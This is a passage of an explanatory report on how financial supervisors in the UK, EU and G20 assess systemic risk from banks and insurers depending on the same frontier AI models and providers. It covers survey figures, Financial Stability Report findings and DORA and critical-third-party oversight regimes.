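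Insurers could set such standards by testing products before covering them, and some already use simulations to estimate how often a model makes errors. But Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports Gallagher Re's view that current tests don't measure whether several insured companies would fail together. An insurer could start by asking every customer which checkpoint its products use, though many customers would have to ask their vendors.

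### What financial supervisors have found

Supervisors can see dependence building up before there are many insurance claims. In their 2026 survey, the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms which of their AI systems matter most to their business. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 53% of these systems used outside suppliers' AI, up from 35% in 2024. In the same survey, 40% of respondents rated critical dependencies on suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within three years.

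These figures don't show how many important systems use the same model. The Bank's conclusions are mostly judgements about risk. Bank of England (2026), a response to a parliamentary inquiry, lists operational risks from AI suppliers as one of four areas that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee monitors. The others are AI in firms' main financial decisions, AI in markets, and cyber threats. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that in April the committee believed firms had not yet deployed agents and other advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that this could change quickly. The Bank was planning tests of "herding", in which AI agents sell at the same time and worsen a market fall.

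The committee was more concerned by July, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described a significant increase in risk because frontier models can find and exploit software weaknesses. According to the banking trade body UK Finance, the committee also named frontier AI providers among the suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once, and mentioned a precautionary shutdown of a shared service as one possible cause.

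The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concludes that developments in frontier AI are making cyber and operational risks more prominent and deepening links across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". But it judges that the British financial system has been resilient so far.

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. In December 2025, its scientific advisers said that concentration among AI suppliers and the use of similar models could increase systemic risk. Francesco Mazzaferro, who heads the board's secretariat, said a year later that AI developers could become critical suppliers as financial firms use their models more widely, according to UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*. His remark implies that he doesn't think they have clearly become critical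 yet.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries. In 2024, it named dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the board and is governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August 2026 that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders". The board can recommend rules but has no power over AI developers.

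### Whether supervisors can oversee model developers

Britain's regime for critical third parties lets regulators demand information from suppliers that many financial firms depend on, assess how well those suppliers would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for them. The Treasury decides which suppliers are covered. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the first four, which regulators began overseeing on 13 July 2026: the local companies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them.

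The law would allow the Treasury to designate a model developer as well. The criteria concern how important a supplier's services are, how many firms use them, and whether a failure could threaten financial stability or confidence. They don't depend on the type of technology. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says there is no limit on the number of designations and that more may follow. Members of Parliament had criticised the Treasury for taking so long to make the first ones.

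Some models may already be partly covered, because the designated cloud companies sell access to them. A bank that uses M through Amazon depends on a company under oversight, but a bank that gets M directly from its developer does not. Oversight extends only to services important to the whole financial sector, though, and whether access to M counts would depend on how widely firms use it. Even then, regulators would examine whether the service can withstand disruption, so a model that stays online but gives wrong credit advice would mainly be the bank's responsibility.

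The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that supervisors choose the critical suppliers using registers of financial firms' contracts for technology services. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes as large cloud companies, data centres, network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology. The law's criteria include how hard a supplier would be to replace, so slow progress on backup models could help bring a developer under oversight.

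No specialist AI company was on the list in early December 2026. Portfolio's *Léptek a hatóságok a történelmi léptékű támadások után* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, expects AI companies to meet the criteria and says they are interested in joining. An official at Ireland's central bank said everybody in the field expected an AI company to be added eventually.

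Until then, EU supervisors influence developers through their customers. Their 31 July 2026 statement on frontier AI imposes no new duties on developers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. However, DORA already requires financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to include audit rights, plans for continuing after a disruption, and help with moving data elsewhere. As with other contract terms, large firms will probably find these easier to obtain from M's developer than small firms will.

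Direct oversight doesn't prevent outages either. Google Cloud and Microsoft were both under direct oversight when they had outages in October and November 2026. Google Cloud's outage disrupted many European financial firms for several hours, and Microsoft's lasted 24 hours. Oversight might have shortened these outages or improved communication during them, but there is no public evidence either way.

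Supervisors have better data on such incidents than on model faults. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports 3,383 major technology incidents at EU financial firms in 2025. About 29% came from failures at outside suppliers, and two-thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption. These figures cover every kind of technology, so they don't show how many incidents involved a foundation model.

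CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) thinks outsourcing to large suppliers can make banks more resilient, because these suppliers often have early access to the models that are best at cybersecurity and know how to use them. A small bank that left its cloud company to avoid a shared failure might therefore become easier to attack. The ECB also worries because most of these suppliers are based outside the EU. It recommends, among other measures, that banks tell customers to keep enough cash in case their bank stops working.
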